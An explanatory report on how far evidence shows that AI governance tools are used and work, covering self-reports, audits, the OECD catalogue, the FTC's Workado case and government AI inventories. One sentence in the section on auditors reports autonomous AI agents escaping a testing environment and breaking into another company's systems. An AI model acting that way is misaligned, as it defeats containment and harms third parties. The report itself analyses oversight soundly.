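# Independent evidence that AI governance tools are used and work

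## What it means for a governance tool to be in use

An AI governance tool is a concrete instrument for assessing, documenting or controlling an AI system, such as a questionnaire, a procedure, a test suite or a piece of software. Governments, companies, universities and charities have published hundreds of them. Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed such tools around the world for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. *Risky Analysis*, their report, sorts the tools into six types, ranging from general guidance to working code and scoring schemes.

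An impact assessment form is a list of questions that a team answers about its own system, usually before launch, such as what the system decides, whom it affects, and what happens to those people when it gets a case wrong. Some forms leave the answers as free text, while others convert them into a score, as in the Canadian government self-assessment that Kaye and Dixon describe.

A fairness toolkit is a code library that compares how a model treats different groups of people. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are well-known examples. Suppose a lending model approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women. The toolkit computes the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, and may offer ways to retrain the model to narrow the gap. People must decide whether 0.75 is unfair in this case, and that is hard. *Ethical AI Governance* (2024), a review of methods for evaluating trustworthy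 AI, reports that practitioners struggle to translate real-world fairness concerns into numbers these toolkits can compute.

A model evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks or prompts and a rule for scoring the model's responses. An engineer runs the suite on a model and gets a table of results. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, publishes testing software of this kind.

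Adoption concerns whether anybody uses a governance tool, and validation concerns whether the tool does what its makers say it does. A tool can easily have one without the other. For example, a fairness toolkit may compute its ratios correctly but have no users in industry, while a large bank may keep a form in every project folder without it changing anything.

### Seven things that "adopted" can mean

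When a company announces that it has adopted a governance tool, it may be making any of these claims:

1. The tool exists.
2. The company obtained it.
3. Someone there tried it once.
4. Staff use it routinely.
5. They use it the way its designers intended.
6. Its use changes decisions.
7. Those changes reduce harm.

Hallam, an invented company, sells landlords software that scores prospective tenants. It says it has adopted an impact assessment form from a government website. What evidence would it have to produce to back up each claim?

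A copy with a date and a version number is enough to show that the form exists. A download record or a file on Hallam's intranet shows that the company obtained it, but not that anyone opened it. One completed form with a date and the name of a real product shows that someone tried it.

In one trial, RAKE, a British research project on responsible innovation, gave a set of prompt cards to delivery managers at Kainos, a software company and the project's main industry partner, and surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the research programme that funded the project, reports that the managers welcomed the cards and found that they prompted useful questions, including whether AI was the right choice at all. This is decent evidence of a trial, but it is a self-report, a statement about a tool by the people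 who made it or who are supposed to use it. Eight weeks with researchers checking in also differ from ordinary working life.

To show that a tool is in routine use, a company needs to know how many times it should have been used as well as how many times it was. Suppose Hallam has eleven completed forms from last year. If it released fourteen models in that time, it assessed 79% of them. The figure of fourteen has to come from somewhere other than the folder of forms, such as the log of software releases, because the folder has no record of models that nobody assessed.

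The form's instructions require the team to finish the assessment before launch and to get a signature from someone outside the team. The file dates show that staff completed seven of the eleven forms after the model had gone live. Four of the fourteen models, or 29%, therefore got the assessment the designers intended, assuming the answers are real. Somebody has to read the answers to check, since a team in a hurry can copy last year's into this year's form. RAi UK warns of this, and calls using a toolkit that has no place in the organisation's normal process "a box-ticking exercise".

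To show that the form changes decisions, Hallam would need different evidence, such as a record linking an answer on the form to something the company then did. This might be a postponed launch, or a change request in which an engineer cites question 12 and removes the applicant's postcode from the model. But the legal department might have had the postcode removed anyway. To rule that out, Hallam would have to compare teams that used the form with similar teams that did not, ideally by randomly choosing which teams got it first. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would mislead, because teams that volunteer are probably more careful.

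The last claim is about people outside the company: that fewer suitable tenants lost a flat because of a bad score. Removing the postcode may achieve nothing if the model can infer it from other data. To test the claim, someone has to track what happened to the applicants, including the rejected ones, with whom Hallam has no further dealings. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reserve the word "effectiveness" for causal evidence of this kind and distinguish it from usability, which is how easily a particular group can use a tool. They concede that nobody yet has a measure for many of the goals of responsible AI. Their review of how developers test these tools found mostly usability studies.

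Each of the seven claims usually depends on the one before it, but not always. A team at Hallam could read the questions, remove the postcode and never file the form, so its decisions would change without any record of use. Whether a team filed all its forms is therefore weaker evidence of its care or neglect than it seems.

### Who does the checking

Hallam could make all seven claims itself, so a landlord deciding whether to buy the software would want to know who else had checked them. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), sets out the standard terms auditors use for this. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines itself, using its own staff or consultants acting on its behalf. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines a supplier, as when a housing association inspects Hallam before signing a contract. A third-party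 assessment comes from an independent organisation that has no direct relationship with the customer or the supplier.

First-party work has advantages. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out that an organisation has the best access to its own material, and that pressure to publish internal reviews can make them less searching. But it concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, since organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would.

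A consultant whom a company hires to give an outside opinion is hard to classify. Under ANSI's definitions, a consultant acting for the company does first-party work. Yet *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit, although Facebook itself hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to do it. The paper notes that others would refuse to call such work "external" because the company pays for it, and recommends examining the actual arrangements rather than relying on the label.

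If Hallam can choose its own assessor by talking to five firms and hiring the most lenient, all five have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between the industry and the firms that audit it.

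Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat an auditor's independence as a scale. An organisation that reviews itself is at the bottom, followed by a second team that reports to the same managers, and then a separate organisation paid by the company it audits. They place most current third-party audits of algorithms at this third level. An auditor at the top of the scale is appointed and paid by someone other than the company it audits, and has an enforceable right of access.

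An assessor can examine only what the company allows, and only for as long as it allows. After autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The paper adds that auditors can also run short of data and computing power, which leaves them able to run fewer tests and less confident in their findings.

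Raji and colleagues cite the audit that the consultancy ORCAA carried out for HireVue, a seller of AI hiring software, as a case where the audited company controlled public access to the findings.

An assessor can do well on some of the four questions and badly on others. A journalist who tests Hallam's software with made-up applicants chooses her own target, takes no money from Hallam and prints what she likes, but she has no inside access. An accounting firm under contract may see everything but have no right to publish any of it. From here on, "third party" therefore means an assessor that is neither the organisation under assessment nor its customer and has no stake in the result. Where a fee gives the assessor some stake, readers can use the four questions to judge how far the label still applies.

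A few more words need fixing, because people use them loosely.

- An audit, in the definition of the international auditing guideline ISO 19011, is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far something meets set criteria.
- An evaluation measures how a system or a tool performs, and need not have a pass mark. Running a test suite is an evaluation.
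- Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or management system meets a named standard.
- Accreditation is one step further back: a recognised authority confirms that the certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

The term "audit" causes the most confusion. German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* observes that laws and policies calling for an audit may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan of auditors, concludes that without common standards, it is hard to verify a claim that a system has been audited, no matter who did the audit. The word also doesn't imply a fixed assurance level, meaning how confident a reader should be in the conclusion.

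### A catalogue of tools, and what a listing tells

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest public collection of AI governance tools, an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. RAi UK says the catalogue has over 1,000 tools, notes that the OECD does not assess whether they are relevant or effective, and finds "little evidence that any of these are widely used".

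A footnote in the white paper updates that number to 939 tools as of 31 July 2025, after the OECD's latest review led to withdrawals. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, counted 938 two weeks earlier, 24 of them trust or quality marks. The catalogue has gained entries since then, including several from August 2026, but the OECD's listing page shows no total, and the July 2025 counts seem to be the latest published.

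RAi UK's paper grew out of an online workshop in April 2025 with researchers, companies and civil servants, and reports no survey of its own. Its finding of "little evidence" of wide use therefore does not establish that use is low. The participants did give reasons to expect low use: developers build most toolkits without much input from users, small firms struggle to justify the cost, and companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a regulation clearly requires something new. However, the British government counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK in November 2024, and these firms presumably have some customers. *Ethical AI Governance* calls questionnaires such as ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list, the most commonly used industry tools. This is consistent with RAi UK's finding, because even the most commonly used tools may be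 rare.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes two ways for a tool to be listed. Anyone, including the tool's maker, may submit it, and OECD staff vet the submission. Software is also added automatically from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, if enough users there have bookmarked or copied it. (The OECD sets the threshold at the 99th percentile in one paragraph and at the 90th in another.) ChatGPT fills in some of the categories for these entries, and a review follows. The OECD invites updates twice a year and removes any tool that has gone two years without one.

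None of these steps tests whether a tool works. The submission form takes a description of at most 80 words, a link, a set of categories and the submitter's relation to the tool. One of the categories is "Adoptability", but the form has no heading for evidence of use or effect. Users can add "use cases", accounts of up to 1,000 words about their experience with a tool. These are self-reports, and a good one may show that somebody tried the tool. The two-year rule usefully removes tools that their owners have abandoned, but a regularly updated tool with no users would stay listed. The OECD says the vetting is meant to ensure accuracy and objectivity, but it also states in its disclosures that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what contributors send in.

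It is not clear that everything in the catalogue is a governance tool. The June 2026 entries include a Norwegian test kit that probes AI systems with hostile prompts and a program for detecting bias in datasets and models, both of which plainly belong. But they also include Amazon Nova Premier, which is a foundation model, and a product that finds anomalies in water use in Amazon's buildings. Dividing the number of tools in use by the number in the catalogue therefore doesn't give the rate of adoption for governance tools.

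The OECD set out to help people find and share tools, and it says explicitly that a listing is not an endorsement. Vendors can still interpret a listing as an endorsement. Holistic AI, a company that sells governance software and bias audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products into the catalogue and introduced the list as "the approved tools". The listing supports the first of the seven claims.

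## Claims by developers and vendors

Readers can check whether a catalogue listing amounts to approval by reading the OECD's disclaimer. Most claims about governance tools are harder to check. A vendor may write that its bias test is accurate, or a bank may state in its annual report that staff assess every model before launch, and readers cannot see the test or the assessments. Many of these self-reports may be true, but companies would often make the same statements if they were false.

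### Why a yes is cheap

Suppose a housing association asks Hallam, before signing a contract, whether it uses its impact assessment form. A salesperson answers, and saying yes will help Hallam win the contract. She can say yes without lying, because the question doesn't define "uses" and staff completed eleven forms last year. Most were completed too late, but the housing association didn't ask about that. If it asks for an example, she will send the best form.

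Vendors have the same freedom on a larger scale when governments ask them how to measure AI systems. In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kate Kaye, co-author of the World Privacy Forum's review, says policymakers sometimes accept the industry's answers without question. Singapore's catalogue of tests for language models, for example, includes scoring methods that OpenAI and Google created. Kaye wants developers involved because they know how their systems work, but she doesn't want them "grading their own homework". Chile's public procurement agency partly addresses this problem in its guidance, where it tells public bodies buying an AI system to work out the right fairness metrics themselves instead of leaving that to the vendor.

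The salesperson at Hallam also runs little risk, because the housing association will probably never see the other ten forms. Breaking a promise to a government can carry just as little risk. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often are not monitored, so a company can claim to take part without changing anything. Survey answers have similar weaknesses, and an auditor paid by the company has some of the same incentives.

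### How much a yes should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates the cases where a claim is true from the cases where it is false. For a company's yes to the question "Do you use this tool?", the formula is:

likelihood ratio = P(yes | user) ÷ P(yes | non-user)

Here P(yes | user) is the probability that a company says yes if it uses the tool, and P(yes | non-user) is the probability that it says yes if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that the answer carries no information, because both groups are equally likely to give it. To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by the ratio:

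odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the companies in an industry routinely use the tool. The odds that any one of them does are then 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. If 95% of users and 60% of non-users say yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. A yes raises the odds to 0.68, which is a probability of about 40%.

Now suppose that someone inspects the companies' records instead of asking, and that the inspection gives a yes for 90% of users and 10% of non-users. The ratio is 9, the odds rise to 3.86, and the probability is about 79%. The same sums in whole companies look like this:

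| Method, applied to 1,000 companies | Yes among the 300 users | Yes among the 700 non-users | Share of yeses that come from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the company | 285 | 420 | 285 of 705 (40%) |
| Inspecting its records | 270 | 70 | 270 of 340 (79%) |

The inspection is far more informative than asking because it rarely counts a company as a user when it isn't one, even though it misses 10% of genuine users and asking misses only 5%. Someone weighing a self-report should therefore think mostly about how many companies that don't use the tool would say they do.

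A figure of 60% doesn't require most non-users to be lying. It includes companies where one team tried the tool once, and companies where the head of policy believes the engineers still fill in a form they have stopped using.

Asking again adds limited evidence. On these numbers, it would take five independent yes answers to match one inspection. A company's website, press release and survey answer cannot be assumed to be independent, because the same few people may have written all three.

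A "no" is much more useful than a "yes" because companies rarely have a reason to deny using a tool they use. Of the 1,000 companies, 15 users and 280 non-users would say no, so a "no" lowers the probability that a company uses the tool from 30% to about 5%.

For most governance tools, the real rates are unknown. To estimate them, researchers would need an independent way to tell which companies use the tool, and having one would reduce the need to ask companies at all.

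### What tool-makers publish about their own tests

A developer with evidence that its tool works has good reason to mention it. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for any sign that the makers of 226 tools had checked the tools' usability or effectiveness. The researchers collected tools from two databases of academic literature and five earlier reviews, and kept those that give a particular group of people something concrete to do, such as run code or answer a questionnaire.

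They found one for 82 of the tools, or 36.3%. (The paper gives the number without any as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144.)

A tool could count towards the 36.3% on the basis of a pilot in a real organisation, a test of its code, or even just a hypothetical case study, in which its makers imagine how somebody might use it. The figure is therefore not the share of tools that work, or even the share that anyone has tried on a real project.

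A hypothetical case is weak evidence that a governance tool works, as model cards illustrate. A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's intended uses and performance. Its inventors illustrated the idea with two hypothetical cases, and Kuehnert and colleagues counted this as validation. Model cards were partly meant to serve the communities that a model affects. But later research, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms that may matter more to those communities.

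Of the 82 validated tools, 64 address developers and only eight address the role of affected communities. This may be partly because testing code is much easier than finding out whether a tenant or a patient is better off.

The count may also overstate the lack of validation. "Not validated" means only that a tool's own documentation mentions no validation, and outside researchers have since tested some of the tools. Expert teams built some of the others, or consulted the people who would use them. The choice of which tools to include may also have affected the figure. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded high-level guidance, which offers little to test, but also very narrow technical methods, which often come with experiments.

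When a tool's documentation mentions no test, the most likely explanations are that nobody ran one or that the result was unimpressive, because developers gain by reporting a good result and need only a paragraph to do it. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that organisations choosing a tool seldom look for evidence beyond its documentation. If so, most buyers of an apparently untested tool see no evidence about whether it works.

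A developer who tests carefully can still build in someone else's mistake. In research that ended in October 2023, Kaye and Dixon searched 18 tools, mostly from governments and international organisations, for three methods that academic researchers had criticised. They found at least one of these methods in seven of the tools. Kaye later described the seven to Hendrix as including "faulty AI fixes".

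Their best example is the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring. An employer works out what share of applicants it selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure disadvantages that group.

The lender in the first section, with its ratio of 0.75, fails this rule. If it approved three more women in every hundred, the ratio would reach 0.80 and it would pass. But the guidelines concern hiring, not lending, and even in hiring they don't treat 80% as a pass mark. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to fail the rule may still be adverse impact, and a larger one may not be. With ten applicants in each group, for instance, a single hire can move the ratio from 1 to 0.5. In June 2023 the chair of the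 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, described the rule as "a check" that investigators use at the start of a case.

Programmers nevertheless wrote the four-fifths rule, an 80% threshold from American employment guidelines, into software. IBM's AI Fairness 360 contains an algorithm called the Disparate Impact Remover, whose documentation cites a 2015 paper that generalises the rule. Singapore's government testing software, AI Verify, then included AI Fairness 360. A company in Singapore could therefore use the threshold without seeing the rule's name. Only one of the 18 tools that Kaye and Dixon reviewed names the rule directly.

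Vendors have also relied on the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies selling algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Three mentioned the rule, and several claimed to test their models for bias and fix any they found. A buyer who reads "tested for bias" may not learn that the test was whether a ratio reached 0.80.

The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, such as how much an applicant's income lowered a credit score. Both are very common, but researchers doubt that they reliably explain complex models.

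The 38% includes any tool that merely mentioned one of the methods. Chile's standard bidding terms count because they mention LIME as a possible explanation tool, and the US Government Accountability Office's framework counts because it names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. The review shows that contested methods had spread through official tools by 2023, but not that the seven tools gave wrong answers. Their publishers may also have revised them since.

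### An accuracy claim and a test of it

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. Such a detector is a modest governance tool because its results can affect students' grades, as Workado's website pointed out. The case is useful because Workado made a numerical claim about the detector that someone then tested.

Workado claimed that its AI-text detector was over 98% accurate on text from all kinds of AI programs, according to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Workado's customers mainly submitted marketing copy.

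According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then published it for anyone to use. Workado's website had said the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the training data included output from ChatGPT but not from other commercial models. *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, adds the complaint's exact figure, 53.2%, and its allegation that Workado had never tested whether the detector lived up to the claim. Workado's website also advertised a paid version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

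Workado claimed 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector, but in the FTC's analysis the detector caught only 53% of AI-written text. The claim looks indefensible whatever the detector's error rate on human writing, because the company made it for every type of AI text. In the FTC's announcement, an official says that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would flag half of AI text and half of human writing, but the FTC's analysis doesn't report how much human writing the detector flagged. If it flagged 53% of human writing too, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and its verdicts would be worthless. If it flagged only 5%, the ratio would be nearly 11, and a flag would be decent evidence even though the detector missed almost half of all AI text.

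The case ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025), a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC.

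The order includes no fine for the original claim, but once it was final, each violation of it could cost Workado up to $53,088. Some of the statements at issue were allegedly on Workado's website in October 2023, about eighteen months before the FTC's complaint.

### Promises to the White House

The FTC could compare Workado's claim with a test result. Wang and colleagues had a harder time finding out whether AI companies had kept their promises to the White House, because almost all the relevant information was internal to the companies.

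Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on what the models can and cannot do.

Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero if the researchers found no such document. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

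The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this area as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the 17% figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8%.

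The 53% score is based on what the companies published, and readers can't tell from those documents whether it overstates or understates how many promises the companies kept. A company may have scored zero on a commitment because it did the work but didn't report it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against model theft. The score may also be too high, because each point relies on the company's own account of what it did.

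Some of the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made images and sound, but half of the 16 got the points automatically because they make no models that produce images or sound. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

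The commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as meeting them. They judged that a company had "empowered" a trust and safety team if it named the team and documented either adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that never overtook its rivals might have had no obligations. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

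The disclosures follow the pattern one would expect when companies choose what to publish. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points for its reporting of limitations and appropriate uses. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, so each could show that it had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

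The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did because of it.

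A year after the first signatures, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found evidence of technical work such as watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that their own results largely agree with the magazine's. This is mildly reassuring about the scoring, but it does not independently confirm the companies' statements, because both exercises relied on them.

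### When a self-report deserves weight

Self-reports are still useful. They are cheap to collect by email, while an inspection takes experts, time and the company's permission. They can also give details that outside evidence seldom does. An engineer can explain why her team removed the applicant's postcode and what else it considered, while an outsider might see only that the postcode is gone.

Sometimes only the developer has the relevant information. Outsiders can't observe, for example, which employees have access to a model's weights. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about this could weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security on the basis of public documents, so caution doesn't fully explain the other companies' silence.

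A specific claim deserves more weight than a vague one if someone can check it. Workado's figure of "98 percent" for its detector was specific and, according to the FTC, wrong. The FTC would have had more trouble refuting a claim that the detector was "highly reliable". The model was also public, so anyone could look up what it was for. Kaye and Dixon propose that every governance tool come with similar details: its developer, its funder, its release date, any test results, and the situations in which people should and should not use it.

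Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence still. The Norwegian students called their model the RoBERTa-academic-detector, after the language model they built on and the kind of text it was meant for. Users could infer from the name that it might work less well on other kinds of text. The name was also a self-report, but it was a better guide to the product than the vendor's advertising.

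The threat of punishment makes a yes more credible by making false yeses rarer. In the illustration above, suppose that a penalty for lying reduced the share of non-users who say yes from 60% to 20%, and that users answered as before. A yes would then raise the probability from 30% to 67%, instead of to 40%. The effect depends on whether companies expect to be checked, so a law that nobody enforces would leave the share of non-users who say yes at roughly 60%.

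The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (May 2025) that the legal standard of evidence for claims about AI performance was still developing, and that it expected the standard to require information about how a company had trained and tested its model. The proposed order against Workado would require the company to hold evidence for its claims. It would also have to post a description of that evidence on its web pages about the product within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works.

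## Surveys and official inventories

When the housing association asked Hallam whether it used its assessment form, it got one company's answer. Surveys collect answers to the same question from hundreds of organisations, and official inventories collect them from every agency of a government, so a reader can compare the answers and work out what share said yes. But each answer is still a self-report with the same weaknesses as the salesperson's yes, and collecting more answers doesn't verify any of them.

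### What 77% of organisations said

In spring 2024 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It wrote up the results with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) says that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance.

Respondents had to answer yes or no to the question "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" The question doesn't name a tool, and a company that had only set up an AI committee could truthfully answer yes. A yes therefore doesn't establish any of the seven claims in the first section.

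The survey's breakdown shows that respondents understood the question loosely. Among respondents whose organisations didn't use AI and had no plans to, 30% said they were working on AI governance. So did 69% of those who weren't sure whether their organisation used AI. The report suggests that the 30% are putting governance in place before they start using AI, which is plausible. But an organisation with no AI systems has nothing to test for bias, so at least for this group, answering yes can't mean that they routinely use a governance tool.

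A more useful question would be whether the respondent's organisation completed an impact assessment of the last AI system it launched, and on what date. Many respondents might have struggled to answer it. In the survey, 61% chose a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance.

The 77% also depends on who took part. About 53% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 8% for organisations with fewer than 100 employees. Most firms are small, so the figure wouldn't describe firms in general even if every answer were accurate. It also depends on how many respondents worked at organisations using AI, because nearly 90% of that group said yes. If half the organisations used AI and the other half had no plans to, the same rates within each group would give about 60% overall.

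Non-response may also skew the result, because someone who works on AI governance every day has more reason to answer 25 questions about it than someone whose employer has never discussed it. The report's account of its method gives no response rate. As an illustration, assume the IAPP invited 2,000 people and 670 answered, about 516 of whom said yes. The true share among those invited would be 26% if everyone who ignored the survey would have said no, and 92% if they would all have said yes. Narrowing this range would require some information about the people who didn't answer.

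Social desirability can also skew survey answers, because people tend to give the answer that makes them look good. A privacy officer who says her employer doesn't use AI governance tools is reporting that it neglects something her profession considers important. Anonymity helps, but not with respondents who sincerely overestimate what their colleagues do.

A bigger sample wouldn't reduce the distortion from vague wording and selective response. It would only reduce the effect of chance, which would move the result by about three percentage points in either direction with 670 people chosen at random and by one point with 6,700.

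### New York City asks every agency

Governments can largely remove non-response by requiring answers. Several now publish registers of the AI systems their agencies use. The UK publishes algorithmic transparency records, standard forms in which public bodies describe such systems. A register is a governance tool because it documents AI systems. It can also show how many systems there are for other governance tools to assess, as the log of software releases did for Hallam.

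New York is one of a few American cities with a detailed public list of their AI systems, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Local Law 35 requires the city's agencies to report on these systems every year. The city calls them "algorithmic tools", but they are not governance tools. The latest edition, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers systems that use machine learning or a similar method of data analysis and that make, or help make, policy decisions that materially affect the public.

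For 2025, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported a total of 86 systems, up from 55 the year before and 31 in 2022. The other 39 reported none.

The entries are much more specific than a survey answer. The city's child welfare agency, for example, describes a model it has used since May 2018 to pick cases for an extra quality review. Staff can review about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations the agency handles each year, and the model ranks open cases by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. The entry also describes the model's training data, how often staff use the model, and how far it can act without them. Outsiders could check most of this if the agency gave them access.

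The city's technology office does not independently check the entries. At a council hearing in October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard, an official from the office, how it ensured that agencies disclosed everything. According to the unofficial transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), Foard said the office advises agencies and discusses their submissions with them, but the agencies decide what to report and certify that they have complied, and "we accept that certification". Auditors call a formal statement like this from the organisation under audit a representation, and they are supposed to back it up with other evidence because it isn't enough on its own.

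Foard also claimed "100% compliance for all 4 years", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). This presumably means that every agency sent in a report, but it doesn't show how many systems the agencies left out.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of his three earlier recommendations. DiNapoli told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). His report also raised concerns about the city's reliance on agencies to report their own systems, and about risk assessments that were voluntary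 or only consultative.

Ray Legendre, a spokesperson for the technology office, replied that the city appreciated the Comptroller's work and was reviewing the recommendations. He added that its March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools.

The record isn't enough to rebut the criticism, because a list can grow and still omit many systems. The rise from 55 to 86 could reflect new systems, better reporting of old ones, or both. If agencies were adding old systems, the earlier lists were incomplete. Each entry gives the date of first use, so readers could check for systems that were already running in 2022 but missing from that year's report.

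Some of the gap is due to the law. An agency could follow Local Law 35 fully and still leave out a program that only helps staff draft emails, because the program wouldn't meet the three conditions. DiNapoli wants a broader inventory of AI tools across agencies. The city may get more scrutiny from a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The City Council voted in 2025 to create the office, which was due by June 2026. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions for it, but City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work.

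### Checking a list from both ends

Auditors test a list for existence and completeness. In an existence test, the auditor picks some entries and checks that each one is real and matches its description. In a completeness test, the auditor looks for items elsewhere, such as in contracts or on a walk round the building, and checks that they are on the list. An existence test of all 86 of New York's entries would not uncover a system that nobody reported.

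The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, checked the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and concluded that one of them wasn't AI. FedScoop's *DHS’s initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn’t AI* identifies it as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a predictive model for sharing information about cyber threats. Two entries are too few to estimate the error rate across all 21 in the inventory at the time. But GAO also found that the department did not routinely verify whether its entries were AI, so there was little reason to trust the other 19 more than these two.

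GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers many more agencies but checks each less deeply. Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 uses of AI. GAO compared their inventories with the federal instructions and found that only five had given full information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing entry for a project's stage of development. This method can't detect systems that an agency left out of its inventory entirely.

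The same review shows why readers should check whether an inventory counts only AI in current use. The federal lists included planned uses, and the agencies said they were currently using AI in only about 200 of the 1,200 cases.

Changes in definitions can also affect the totals. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that uses of AI reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. But the totals at NASA and the Department of Energy fell over the same period, and officials there attributed the drop to a clearer definition of research and development in the reporting instructions. GAO checked the data for problems such as duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview.

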